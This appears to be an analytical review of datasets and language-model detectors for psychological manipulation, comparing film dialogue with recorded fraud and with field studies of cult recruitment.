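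LegalCon is the most independent of the three. Sheshanarayana and colleagues compiled their own list of eleven techniques from research on courtrooms and psychology, and consulted psychology professors about it. But the four researchers also did all the labelling, partly with suggestions from language models. On a sample of 100 dialogues, their kappa was 0.68 for whether there was manipulation and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. Their agreement on the techniques, measured with the similar Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.41.

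### What detectors score on each dataset

The ReaMent team tested several models on the consensus version of MentalManip, the equivalent version of ReaMent, and LegalCon. The large models, all from 2025 or earlier, were given no examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its first row is calculated from the published test sets.

| Detector | Films (MentalManip) | Web video (ReaMent) | Courtrooms (LegalCon) |
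|---|---|---|---|
| A program that flags everything | 69.1 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.9 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 63.0 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 72.0 | 70.8 | 50.5 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, untrained | 69.8 | 70.6 | 59.6 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained with MentalMAD | 78.6 | 80.0 | 91.3 |

GPT-5 Chat looks about equally good on films and web video, but it hardly beats the program that flags everything. On web video, its advantage is about four dialogues out of 671. Like that program, it flagged most of the harmless dialogues, about 80% of those from films and about 85% of those from web video.

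On LegalCon's courtroom conversations, the same model made the opposite mistake. It missed more than half of the manipulative conversations and flagged only about 5% of the harmless ones. LegalCon uses different labels and much longer conversations, so the similar results on films and web video may be due in large part to the two teams choosing and labelling their dialogues in similar ways.

Whether film scores at least rank the models correctly depends on the metric. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy of the four large models on films and the lowest on web video. Under macro-F1, which penalises flagging everything, all four kept the same order on both, with Haiku first and GPT-5 Chat last. But the three models below Haiku were within half a point of each other on web video, so their order could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Chat came first on LegalCon by both metrics.

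The last row of the table shows MentalMAD, the team's method for training small models. It has three stages:

1. LLaMA3-70B takes two training dialogues with the same label, combines lines that do different jobs in the conversation, and rewrites the result as a new dialogue. It then considers why the originals had their label and revises the new dialogue to suit. For films and web video, this added 1,700 manipulative dialogues each, plus harmless ones in proportion.
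2. The same model writes a correct explanation of each label, a wrong explanation, and feedback on what is wrong with it. The feedback matters most for harmless dialogues. It is easy to point to a threat, but hard to explain why a dialogue contains nothing bad unless someone has made a false accusation to refute.
3. The small model learns from all of this material at first, then only from the labels and correct explanations, and finally only from the labels.

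Three people checked 200 of the invented dialogues, and at least two of them accepted the label in 186 cases. Eleven of the fourteen failures were dialogues that LLaMA3-70B was meant to make harmless. Still, the invented dialogues seem to help, since MiniCPM3-4B's accuracy on ReaMent fell from 79.7% to 76.0% when they were left out.

The 91.3% on LegalCon looks too good. Two labellers with a kappa of 0.68 would agree on only about 85% of the conversations, if they each marked manipulation as often as it appears in the final labels. The model may have learned to distinguish Supreme Court arguments from television quarrels. If the labellers found more manipulation on television, making that distinction would be enough for a high score. Separate results for each source would show whether this happened.

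Sheshanarayana and colleagues reached only 73.1% on LegalCon with their system, CLAIM. CLAIM first summarises each speaker's intentions, as Ma and colleagues had done for film dialogue. Four copies of Mistral-7B, a small model trained on LegalCon, then split the work. One looks for manipulation, another names the manipulator and the techniques, a third collects evidence, and the last combines the answers. Without that training, Mistral-7B scored 66.7% when given five examples. The difference is about ten conversations in a test set of around 160, and it may come from the training rather than the division of labour. CLAIM named the right manipulator 61% of the time.

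The results on reality television are harder to interpret, and it would be unwise to conclude much from them. Khanna and colleagues had GPT-4o first list what each person said and did, with any inconsistencies, and then judge whether there was manipulation and of what kind. They report an accuracy of 42% at naming techniques on MultiManip and 45% on MentalManip, compared with 27% and 11% when they asked a plain question. For the 42% result, they also report a precision of 0.31, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.37. An F1 cannot be higher than both the precision and the recall it comes from, so either one of the figures is wrong or the team averaged them in different ways.

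### Nobody seems to have trained on film and tested on speech

MiniCPM3-4B scored 78.6% on films after training on films, and 80.0% on web video after training on web videos. Because it was trained and tested on the same kind of source each time, these similar scores don't show that film dialogue is as good as real speech for training. GPT-5 Chat's scores don't show this either, because the team did not train it on any of the datasets.

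A useful cross-corpus test would compare how well a detector trained on MentalManip and one trained on ReaMent perform on ReaMent. If the film-trained model also scored around 80%, that would be good evidence that what it learned carries over. If it scored around 70%, it would be no better than flagging everything. Both datasets are public and the models are small enough to train on two graphics processors, but surprisingly, neither the ReaMent paper nor any later one appears to report such a test. A good result would still be only partial evidence, given where ReaMent's labels came from and how much of it may be scripted.

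The closest published experiment concerns deception. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short clips from 15 films and 151 games of Werewolf, then tested it on 121 videos from real trials. Its accuracy in telling truthful from deceptive speakers rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, which amounts to eleven more videos classified correctly. This is mildly encouraging, but the test was small, and the improvement might have come entirely from the games because they trained the model on films and games together.

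### How many alarms would be right

Suppose, generously, that the trained MiniCPM3-4B did exactly as well on ordinary conversation as on these test sets. The ReaMent team published its full counts:

| | Films | Web video |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, flagged | 362 | 424 |
| Manipulative, missed | 41 | 48 |
| Harmless, flagged | 84 | 86 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 96 | 113 |

Recall is 90% on both films and web video, but the false positive rate is 47% on films and 43% on web video. Precision is as high as 81% and 83% only because about 70% of the test dialogues are manipulative.

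ReaMent also gives a rough idea of how common manipulation is before anyone filters for it. The team ended up with 3,417 manipulative dialogues from a pool of 102,000, or 3.35%. This is best treated as a minimum, because they never labelled most of the pool and discarded some of what they did label. The dialogues came from YouTube, and the share on a bank's phone line could be much lower.

At that prevalence, 10,000 conversations would include 335 manipulative ones, and the detector would catch about 301 of them. With the film false positive rate, it would also flag about 4,510 of the 9,665 harmless ones, so about 6% of its alarms (301 of 4,811) would be correct. With the web-video rate, it would raise about 4,177 false alarms, and about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Even if manipulation were three times as common, at 10%, fewer than one in five alarms would be correct.

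Another small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, raised fewer false alarms after the same training. On web video, it flagged 23% of harmless dialogues and still caught 83% of manipulative ones, which would give a precision of about 11%.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because many of ReaMent's harmless dialogues, like MentalManip's, had first been flagged by a filter. But for even half of MiniCPM3-4B's alarms to be correct at a prevalence of 3.35%, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 3%. Researchers could test whether it would fall that far on everyday talk by running the detector on the tens of thousands of unlabelled ReaMent snippets and checking a sample of the alarms.

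### Reading film dialogue aloud

All of these tests use text, although manipulation often depends on tone of voice. MultiManip's labellers said anger was especially hard to judge from a transcript. In *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore made a spoken version of MentalManip called SpeechMentalManip. They had six synthetic voices read the lines because the scripts have no timings and the films are under copyright, which made the original soundtracks hard to use.

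Chen and colleagues played the clips to Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts audio, after giving it four labelled examples. It identified only 87 of 250 manipulative dialogues (35%), but correctly classified 74 of 90 harmless ones (82%). Nearly half of its correct detections were for intimidation, although intimidation makes up only 14% of the technique labels in the consensus version of MentalManip. They suspect that the model responded to stern or warm voices and gave too little weight to the words.

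Chen and colleagues conclude that models miss more manipulation in speech than in text. But the text results they use for comparison come from other models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, so the difference could be due to the models rather than the medium. They also rejected two models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, because these flagged too many harmless clips in early trials. The model they kept was less inclined to flag clips, so the manipulation it missed may partly reflect how they chose it. Speech evidently makes manipulation harder for models to judge, but the experiment doesn't establish whether it leads them to flag too little or too much.

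The team also asked eight students to judge 100 dialogues from the consensus version, half of which were originally labelled manipulative. The students' majority answer matched the original label for 72% of the dialogues when they read them and 56% when they listened to them. Guessing would match 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.44 and 0.12.

The synthetic voices are a likelier cause, since hearing a real conversation probably wouldn't make manipulation that much harder to recognise. The software produced each line separately, and the team joined the lines with a fifth of a second of silence between them. A sarcastic reply could easily sound sincere, and nobody interrupts. Chen and colleagues accept that such voices may not convey manipulation well. Their recordings are as tidy as a script but lack an actor's performance, so we can learn little from them about how well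 people or models would do with real voices.

The 72% for reading is more troubling because it has nothing to do with the voices. MentalManip's three original labellers had all agreed on each of these dialogues, yet the new readers found no manipulation in 19 of the 50 labelled manipulative and found some in 9 of the 50 labelled non-manipulative. A detector that always agreed with these readers would have scored only 72% on the sample.

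## Con-artist stories compared with recorded fraud

Fraud is probably the easiest kind of manipulation to compare with fiction. Writers have long written about swindlers, and fraud leaves more records than most abuse, including police tapes, emails and huge numbers of complaints. If any fiction contains the right tactics, con-artist stories should. They match recorded fraud fairly well, at least when the writer has studied real cases. MentalManip matches it less well because its list of techniques has no specific label for several of the most common fraud tactics.

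### *The Big Con* and *The Sting*

David Maurer was an American linguist who studied criminal slang. For *The Big Con* (1940) he talked to professional swindlers and recorded how they worked as well as how they spoke. Their biggest swindles were staged. One man found a rich traveller and won his confidence, and a second explained a slightly dishonest way for them all to make money. The gang let the victim win a little, sent him home to fetch all the money he could raise, and took it from him in a fake betting shop or brokerage full of accomplices. Then they sent him away, sometimes after faking a killing so that he would be afraid to go to the police.

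*The Sting* (1973) follows this pattern closely. In 1930s Chicago, two con men convince a gangster that they can get horse-racing results before the bookmakers do. They let him win, take half a million dollars from him in a fake betting shop, and finish with a staged shooting. Maurer sued over the resemblance, and the case was settled.

The film is therefore decent evidence of how one kind of swindle worked. But much of the deception is in the set and the acting, so a transcript of what the con men say to the gangster would contain a lot of ordinary talk about betting. The gangster is also a murderer who thinks he is cheating a bookmaker, which lets the audience enjoy his ruin. The real victims Maurer described had usually agreed to something dishonest too, which made them reluctant to complain. It is much less clear that modern victims have agreed to anything dishonest.

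### Tricks staged for television

*The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that began in 2006, was closer to an experiment. Its presenters ran well-known scams on members of the public in front of hidden cameras, then gave the money back. Frank Stajano, a computer-security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, one of the presenters, used these scams to work out general principles about how victims behave.

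Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson (2019), in *The gift of the gab*, list ten techniques that appeared in the staged scams. Six come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied salespeople and other professional persuaders:

- Reciprocity: doing someone a favour so that they feel they owe one.
- Commitment and consistency: getting a small agreement first, because people like to go on as they have begun.
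- Liking: being friendly, or pointing out things in common.
- Authority: claiming an important position, or referring to someone who has one.
- Scarcity: saying that time or supplies are short.
- Social proof: saying that other people have already agreed.

A seventh, "need and greed", means offering something the victim badly wants. Stajano and Wilson added the other three. Distraction keeps the victim's mind off the danger. Kindness, which Van Der Zee and colleagues call sympathy, exploits the victim's wish to help. Dishonesty means drawing the victim into something illegal so that they won't report the fraud, as the con men do in *The Sting*.

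A staged scam can show that a trick works on some people who don't know they are being tricked, but not how often it works, because the producers choose which attempts to broadcast. The programme was also bound to favour quick tricks played face to face, because each scam had to fit into a few minutes of television and the presenters couldn't threaten people with arrest, court them for months or take their life savings.

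Van Der Zee and colleagues tested how well the ten techniques describe a different kind of fraud. In early 2014 they collected 2,112 adverts for homes to rent in British cities from the classified adverts website Craigslist. They posed as people who had just been offered university jobs and wrote to the advertisers who looked suspicious. This led to 44 conversations with an estimated 21 fraudsters, who sent 183 emails.

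Four of Cialdini's techniques were common in the emails, with commitment and consistency in 54%, liking in 47%, authority in 42% and scarcity in 31%. Of the techniques that came from studies of scams, sympathy appeared in 26%, need and greed in 2%, distraction in under 2% and dishonesty in none. The figure for need and greed is misleading because the bait was in the fake adverts, 68% of which listed a rent well below the usual level for the area. Distraction is probably more useful in the street than by email.

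The victims weren't dishonest. Renting a flat isn't a crime, so the fraudsters had no way to make them complicit. Some other scams do make the victim complicit, such as emails that ask the victim to pose as a dead man's relative and claim an inheritance. But someone who knew about fraud only from *The Sting* would expect far more victims to be dishonest.

The team also had to add two techniques. Establishing credibility, for example by offering a reference from a former tenant, appeared in 54% of the emails. Removing objections appeared in 39%. One fraudster had no real flat to let, so he could offer tenants a stay of a month or five years, furnished or unfurnished.

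### What fraudsters said on tape

The best record of fraudsters' own words comes from American police work between 1995 and 2003. Investigators found elderly people whom fraudsters were calling repeatedly, diverted the calls to their own offices, answered as the victim and recorded the conversations. The Consumer Fraud Research Group, led by the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, analysed 128 transcripts from a collection of 650 tapes.

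Despite its title, the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study Final Report* (2006) reports results from tapes of seven kinds of fraud: investments, coins, credit cards and identity theft, sweepstakes, lotteries, travel, and "recovery rooms", which offer to recover money lost in an earlier scam. The researchers counted 1,103 uses of 13 tactics, an average of 8.6 per transcript.

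| Tactic | Uses |
|---|---|
| Phantom fixation: dangling the prospect of wealth | 248 |
| Scarcity: making the offer seem rare | 168 |
| Source credibility: claiming to be from a known, legitimate business | 121 |
| Comparison: setting the price beside a higher one | 102 |
| Friendship: appearing to be the victim's friend | 99 |
| Commitment: using an early promise against the victim | 63 |
| Social consensus: making it seem that everyone is buying | 59 |
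| Reciprocity: doing a small favour | 56 |
| Landscaping: arranging the conversation so that every choice leads to the same place | 53 |
| Profiling: asking questions to find the victim's weak spots | 52 |
| Fear: frightening or intimidating the victim | 42 |
| Authority: playing an authority figure | 25 |
| Dependent: playing someone young and helpless | 15 |

Fear accounts for under 4% of the uses, while intimidation makes up 14% of the technique labels in the consensus version of MentalManip. The two projects counted in different ways, so the exact difference means little, but it is plausible that fear is less common in telephone fraud because a frightened victim might hang up.

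The researchers also found that legitimate salespeople use the same tactics. Van Der Zee and colleagues similarly write that the emails they studied reminded them of car dealers' pitches. An honest salesperson can also be friendly, mention a rival buyer and compare prices, so a detector that looks for these tactics will raise many false alarms. The difference between fraud and honest selling is often a fact outside the conversation, such as whether the flat exists.

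The tapes have limits too. The investigators were only pretending to be interested, so the counts measure what fraudsters tried rather than what worked. Because the fraudsters believed they were calling people they already knew to be good targets, the tapes may contain few first approaches to strangers.

### What victims report

Complaints from the public cover far more cases. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PsyScam*, labelled 1,126 reports from American complaint sites with nine techniques. Six are Cialdini's, although authority also covers impersonation and scarcity also covers urgency. The others are phantom riches (the promise of unlikely gains), fear and intimidation, and "pretext and trust" (making up a story to seem credible). A language model proposed the labels, and people checked them. Authority and impersonation received 686 labels, pretext and trust received 615, and reciprocity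 received only 40.

After training on these reports, the small model RoBERTa named the techniques with an F1 of 0.87, although it got the complete set right for only 44% of reports. The best F1 for naming techniques in MentalManip was 0.49. The difference doesn't show that fraud is easier to recognise than manipulation in a film, because many victims' reports explain how the trick worked, which makes the labels much easier to guess. The human labellers also mostly checked a language model's suggestions instead of labelling the reports from scratch, which may have made the labels more regular.

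*PsyScam* treats techniques separately, but fraudsters combine them into familiar stories. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* sorts 32,746 reports into 18 of these stories, in six groups:

- Consumer and service scams: fake shops, insurance or warranties, online purchases and deliveries, financial services, and technical support.
- Authority scams: impersonating the government, or the police and courts.
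- Windfall scams: lotteries, grants, investments, and deals that are too good to be true.
- Extortion: threats to release sexual images, or claims to have hacked the victim.
- Employment scams: fake job offers, and work that the fraudster never pays for.
- Relationship scams: fake charities, fake relatives in trouble, and "pig butchering", in which the fraudster builds a relationship before asking for money or an investment.

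Software first grouped reports with similar wording, and the researchers merged the groups. People then labelled about 2,400 reports, and the software extended their labels to similar reports. Three-quarters of the reports contained at least two techniques. In the 6,050 reports with usable loss figures, each extra technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss, after adjusting for the type of scam and the report's length. The extra techniques may not have caused the higher losses, because a longer fraud gives the fraudster time both to use more techniques and to take more money.

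In *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud*, Wen, Ogot and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of information into a form that investigators could use. Their schema has 35 questions, 11 of them about manipulation, and they applied it to 10,994 reports from eight public sources, including *PsyScam*. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions about manipulation. On a sample of 228 reports, it agreed with two human labellers about as well as they agreed with each other (average kappas of 0.69 and 0.68). The table shows the percentage of reports that mention each of several tactics.

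| Tactic | Spoofing and phishing | Romance | Cryptocurrency investment | Sextortion | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | 73.5 | 14.4 | 27.0 | 2.6 | 14.1 |
| Threats | 26.4 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 81.3 | 1.8 |
| Time pressure | 20.9 | 12.7 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Affection or flattery | 3.4 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Growing demands for money | 7.1 | 30.5 | 58.5 | 48.9 | 42.8 |
| Promised riches | 4.5 | 28.4 | 42.7 | 2.2 | 12.2 |
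| Move to a private channel | 1.8 | 9.3 | 22.6 | 46.7 | 30.3 |

Threats are nearly universal in sextortion and rare in job scams, so no film corpus could have the right mix of tactics for fraud in general. A film corpus could still contain every important tactic, but MentalManip's list leaves some out.

### Matching film techniques to fraud

The table compares MentalManip's eleven techniques with the labels and examples in the fraud records. The matches are judgements, because the lists use different definitions.

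| MentalManip's technique | Closest match in the fraud records |
|---|---|
| Denial | No label, though some rental fraudsters insist that they are not after the victim's money |
| Evasion | No label, though most rental emails left a question unanswered |
| Feigning innocence | No label |
| Rationalisation | Partly establishing credibility, which includes excuses for odd arrangements |
| Playing the victim | Sympathy (26% of rental emails) and playing a helpless dependant (15 uses on the tapes) |
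| Playing the servant | Partly fake charities |
| Shaming or belittlement | No label |
| Intimidation | Fear (42 uses on the tapes) and threats (81% of sextortion reports) |
| Brandishing anger | No label of its own; the rental study counts aggression towards a doubtful victim as reciprocity |
| Accusation | No label, though one rental fraudster told a victim who backed out that she was disappointing |
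| Persuasion or seduction | Friendship, promised riches, scarcity, reciprocity, commitment and social proof |

Only three of the eleven techniques have a clear match, and one of those, persuasion or seduction, is very broad. Most of the techniques with no match are ways of handling a complaint. Someone who lives or works with their victim has to answer complaints, but a fraudster can disappear. In 63% of the business and investment fraud reports in Wen and colleagues' data, the fraudster cut off contact after receiving payment.

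The reverse comparison is worse for MentalManip. On the tapes, only fear and playing the dependant correspond to one of its narrower techniques. The other 1,046 of the 1,103 uses, or 95%, would have to count as persuasion or seduction, or go unlabelled. Four gaps matter most:

- Impersonated authority: fraudsters claimed to represent an official body or company in 74% of spoofing and phishing reports.
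- Urgency and scarcity: scarcity was the second most common tactic on the tapes.
- Promised riches: this was the most common tactic on the tapes.
- Secrecy and isolation: fraudsters tell victims not to discuss the matter with anyone who might warn them.

A labeller could perhaps classify the first three as persuasion or seduction, although a false warning that a bank account will close in 24 hours isn't much like seduction. A bank that wanted to warn its customer would also need to know which tactic the caller was using.

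The fraud studies also have trouble measuring secrecy and isolation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that *PsyScam* has no label for enforced isolation, although victims mention it. Wen and colleagues tried to improve on this with a question about moving to private channels, but a victim can move from a dating site to WhatsApp without hiding the conversation from family. None of these studies counts how often fraudsters demand secrecy.

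The fraud lists also agree with each other, for example on authority and scarcity, partly because most of them start from Cialdini's six principles. Even the tape researchers chose most of their tactics from earlier research before the main analysis. Van Der Zee and colleagues found two more techniques when they looked for things that didn't fit, and there may well be others.

### The single con and the reused script

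Con-artist films are usually about one brilliant plan for one victim, whereas recorded fraud is more like telephone sales. *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (Shadel and Pak, 2007) describes forms that police seized from boiler rooms, offices where teams of fraudsters make sales calls. An "opener" rang first and filled in the person's age, income and marital status, how long they had been playing lotteries, and how excited they sounded. One opener had also written in the margin, "Husband died of cancer- ask to donate to cancer society." A "closer" then rang with a pitch to suit the answers.

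In *The Sting*, different people make the first approach and carry out the final swindle. This is realistic, because the gangs Maurer described divided the work the same way. But the film's con men put all their effort into one rich victim, while a boiler room could repeat its procedure with everyone on a list. Wen and colleagues describe modern crime syndicates that train trafficked workers to follow shared scripts.

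The rental fraudsters also reused their material. Van Der Zee and colleagues had more than one conversation with seven of them, and all seven sent some scripted emails. Typically they began with a script and wrote their own replies only when the customer hesitated about paying. One carelessly sent the same email three times, and others signed with a different name from the one they had given earlier. Another tried to hurry a customer along by forwarding an email from a rival tenant, but that tenant was looking for a home in New Hampshire.

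The sample may exaggerate the fraudsters' carelessness. The researchers wrote only to advertisers who looked suspicious, and bad spelling was one of their warning signs, so it is unsurprising that 98% of the conversations contained several mistakes. The best fraudsters may have posted adverts that looked genuine, in which case the researchers never contacted them. Even the suspicious adverts were hard to judge, as 55 of the 119 proved to be scams, 52 were genuine, and the researchers remained unsure about 12.

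These fraudsters had one ingenious trick. In about a third of the conversations, they asked the customer to prove they could pay by wiring money to a trusted friend and then sending a scan of the receipt. The details on the receipt were enough for an accomplice to collect the money first, although the request seemed safe because only the friend was supposed to be able to collect it. The trick took no unusual charm and could work on one customer after another.

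Complaint data suggest that reuse is widespread. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* linked reports that shared a web domain, internet address, email address or phone number. The largest cluster contained 3,809 reports and covered all 18 scenarios. This probably overestimates how much any one gang does, because unrelated fraudsters could easily share a host. In a smaller cluster, for example, two of the internet addresses belonged to Shopify, which hosts online shops.

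Fraud is easier to detect when fraudsters reuse scripts. Once somebody has reported a script, a program can look for the same words in other people's messages. Screenwriters try not to repeat each other, so the value of film dialogue would have to come from more general patterns.

Recorded fraud can also last much longer than a scene. The three stages in *PreScam*, by Sun and colleagues, preserve the order of events, but the victim may have compressed weeks of messages into a few hundred words, and the middle stage, engagement, averages only 3.87 rounds. The instructions to the language model also required every round to contain a persuasion technique, so the model had to merge exchanges without one into a neighbouring round or move them to the beginning or end. Much of the small talk in a long romance scam would therefore disappear, as it would in a film.

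Timing was hard for language models even in this shortened form. Sun and colleagues tested whether four models, all from 2025 or earlier, could predict if a scam was about to enter its final stage. The models scored between 63% and 70% on a measure for which guessing scores 50%. A simple program given only the current round number scored 78%, and a small model trained on the reports reached 83%. The language models were better at predicting what the fraudster would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 79% of the fraudster's real future actions when it could list any number of them, and 64% when its list had to be the right length. This suggests that many scams follow familiar scripts, although victims may also retell them in a familiar way.

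### Who reports a fraud, and what they leave out

Victims' reports are a biased standard for judging fiction, because they come only from people who realised what had happened and chose to say so. The NASD Investor Education Foundation's researchers interviewed 165 people who had verifiably lost at least $1,000. Only 20% to 60% admitted that they had been victims of fraud, depending on how the question was worded. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* reports a similar gap in a broader survey: 11% of respondents had lost money in a probable fraud, but only 4% said they had been victims when asked directly. The most successful manipulation may be the least likely to appear in the data, since its victims never find out.

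People who report a fraud leave things out. Wen and colleagues found affection or flattery in only 4.9% of romance-scam reports, although romance scams depend on it. More of these reports mention promised riches. Victims may be embarrassed, or may not think of affection as a tactic. The model that labelled the reports may also have missed it, and even the two human labellers agreed only moderately on this question (kappa 0.48). A researcher who took 4.9% as the true rate would wrongly conclude that love stories exaggerate the role of charm in romance scams.

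The victims' reports also lack detail. When the model identified fake credentials or a similar pretext, its supporting evidence included a specific detail, such as a name, date or amount, only 11% of the time. The figure was 18% for time pressure and 22% for threats.

Film scripts have the opposite fault, since they give the full wording of invented conversations. The undercover tapes are better than either for training a detector on how manipulators talk, but they are more than twenty years old, and the person answering the telephone was an investigator.

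## Cult recruitment in fiction and in field studies

Cult recruitment is harder to judge than fraud, where investigators can usually establish that a flat didn't exist or that the money disappeared. A mother may think a group tricked her son out of a career, while the son thinks he has found God, and researchers have argued for about fifty years over which of them is right. Field studies agree much more on how recruitment usually starts. Members befriend someone, sometimes hide which group they belong to, and ask for a little more commitment each time. Fictional cults tend to be more sinister, so a detector trained on them would probably rely on the wrong signs.

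### Cults on screen

Screen cults usually have a charismatic leader and followers who can't think for themselves, and they are hard to leave. Conversion is often sudden. In "The Joy of Sect", a 1998 episode of *The Simpsons*, Homer resists the usual techniques until the recruiters sing about their leader to the tune of the *Batman* theme, which converts him immediately. *Unbreakable Kimmy Schmidt* (2015) begins with the rescue of four women whom a preacher has kept in a bunker for years. Both are comedies, and their jokes depend on viewers already knowing what a cult is supposed to be like.

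The religion scholar Lynn Neal traced this stereotype through fictional television from 1958 to 2008 in *"They're Freaks!"* (2011). Laycock (2013), in *Where do they get these ideas?*, looks at how popular culture has influenced ideas about cults. These ideas have spread beyond religion. Thomas (2023) describes a former British home secretary calling a left-wing campaign group "a little cult" on election night, and lists what people associate with the word: brainwashed followers, a lack of reason, and excessive devotion to a charismatic leader.

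*Cultsploitation and True Believers* (Christianity Today, 2016) discusses several dramas that take believers more seriously and explore why people join cults. But one of them, *Midnight Special*, opens with the characters already fleeing the cult, so it contains little recruitment dialogue for a dataset.

*Ticket to Heaven* (1981) is much closer to the field studies. It draws on the journalist Josh Freed's account of a friend who joined the Unification Church, a movement founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, whose followers became known as Moonies. In the film, cheerful new acquaintances invite a man to the country soon after a break-up and keep him busy with singing, games and lectures. Even so, the plot requires him to convert, and to do so quickly, whereas a real guest could go home at the end of the weekend without joining.

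The stereotype could affect labels as well as scripts. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes a 1979 survey in Washington, DC, that asked about a cult the researchers had made up. One in ten people claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter had an unfavourable opinion of it. Feelings were unusually strong at the time because more than 900 members of the People's Temple had died at Jonestown in Guyana two months earlier. But Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, cites a later poll of 383 people in Nevada in which 30% agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone join a religious cult. Labellers who hold that view may mark a friendly remark as manipulative simply because a cult member made it.

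### Friendship before belief

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, observed a small religious group on the American West Coast from early 1962 to mid-1963. They gave it a false name, but it was the Unification Church, then almost unknown in America. The two sociologists also interviewed converts, their families and workmates, and people who had shown interest without joining. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15, from which they derived seven conditions. A convert:

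1. had felt acute tension for a long time, for example over a failed ambition or an unhappy marriage
2. saw problems in religious terms rather than psychiatric or political ones
3. had started searching for a new faith because ordinary churches seemed inadequate
4. met the group at a turning point, such as after moving to a new town or failing at college
5. formed a close bond with at least one member
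6. had no close ties outside the group, or none that held them back
7. spent time with members every day.

The first six were enough to make someone profess belief. The seventh turned believers into people who would work for the group.

The bond often formed while the recruit still had doubts about the doctrine. Lofland and Stark describe conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The group's missionary first won over a woman called Bertha, then two of her neighbours, one neighbour's husband, and his workmate. Ties to people outside the group could also draw recruits away from it. A newly married student gave up the group because his wife was unhappy with it, although he still thought its message was probably true.

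Some of this friendliness was deceptive. In a footnote, Lofland and Stark mention that members recruited mainly by going to other religious gatherings and pretending to be seekers. At one retreat, a young housewife noticed a member called Lester, who had come to find converts. She felt an immediate love for him and sought him out. A transcript of their meeting would show that she approached him, and their opening words would not reveal why he was there.

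Commitment could also build slowly. One woman left her flat and moved in with the group after about 11 months of "subtle and not-so-subtle pressures". Within two months of moving, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication.

The seven conditions fit all the converts, but this is weak evidence because Lofland and Stark derived the conditions from the same people. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including Lofland and Stark's. Only close bonds and intensive contact with members seemed essential. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the conditions on converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and thought only intensive contact was essential. Joining a choir probably requires intensive contact with members too, so neither result does much to distinguish a cult from any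 other group.

Friendship matters in conventional religion too. In 1980 Stark and William Bainbridge reported that people were much more likely to join the Mormon church if they first made friends with Mormons. Stark later put the success rate at about one in a thousand when missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, and about one in two when they first met someone at the home of a Mormon friend or relative. People who accept such an invitation are probably more interested to begin with, so friendship probably doesn't explain the whole difference. According to *Networks and Religion* (2014), a blog post about this research, guidance for Mormons advised building the friendship first and avoiding or playing down religion until later.

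Friends and relatives also keep people in a group. Everton, in a review also called *Networks and Religion*, reports Stark and Bainbridge's figures for a group that expected the world to end soon. The group lost 14% of its leaders' direct relatives, 25% of people related only to those relatives, and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. The Hare Krishnas were an exception to recruitment through friends because they required members to cut their outside ties. Isolation, which fraudsters also use, can therefore make it harder for a group to grow.

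### Most guests went home

Cult recruitment succeeded far less often in a field study by Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, than it does on television, where a weekend with a cult is enough to make most people join. Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years (*Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, 2011). A 1984 Spectator review of her book on the study puts the share who were full-time members two years later at 4%.

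Out of every 1,000 guests, about 100 joined and 40 were still full-time members two years later. This is hard to reconcile with irresistible mind control. But 4% is still fairly high for a short workshop, considering what members gave up to work full-time for the organisers. The guests had already agreed to attend, so the rate among everyone members approached in the street must have been much lower.

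Besides counting, Barker gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups, interviewed a random sample of members for eight hours or more each, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. At the workshops, hosts never left a guest alone and paid constant compliments. In Liverpool someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". A detector might reasonably flag this much flattery, but it would also flag harmless flattery, such as the compliments people pay on quite a few first dates.

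### The dispute over brainwashing

Robert Lifton, a psychiatrist, studied people who had been through "thought reform" programmes in Communist China. In 1961 he described eight themes of these programmes, including control over information and contacts, a demand for purity, repeated confession, and jargon that discourages thought. Later writers applied his themes to cults, although most cult members, unlike many of his subjects, had not been prisoners.

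In *The process of brainwashing*, the psychologist Margaret Singer lists six conditions: keeping the person unaware of the plan to change them, controlling their time and surroundings, making them feel powerless and dependent, suppressing old behaviour, rewarding new behaviour, and allowing no real criticism of the group's ideas. She considers imprisonment and open violence counterproductive. The changes come in steps too small to notice. In her example, a young man arrives at a lecture, sees a row of shoes and takes off his own, then lowers his voice because everyone else is speaking softly. He has questions but doesn't ask them. When he politely declines to come again, two men hurry him out of the back door so that nobody else will hear.

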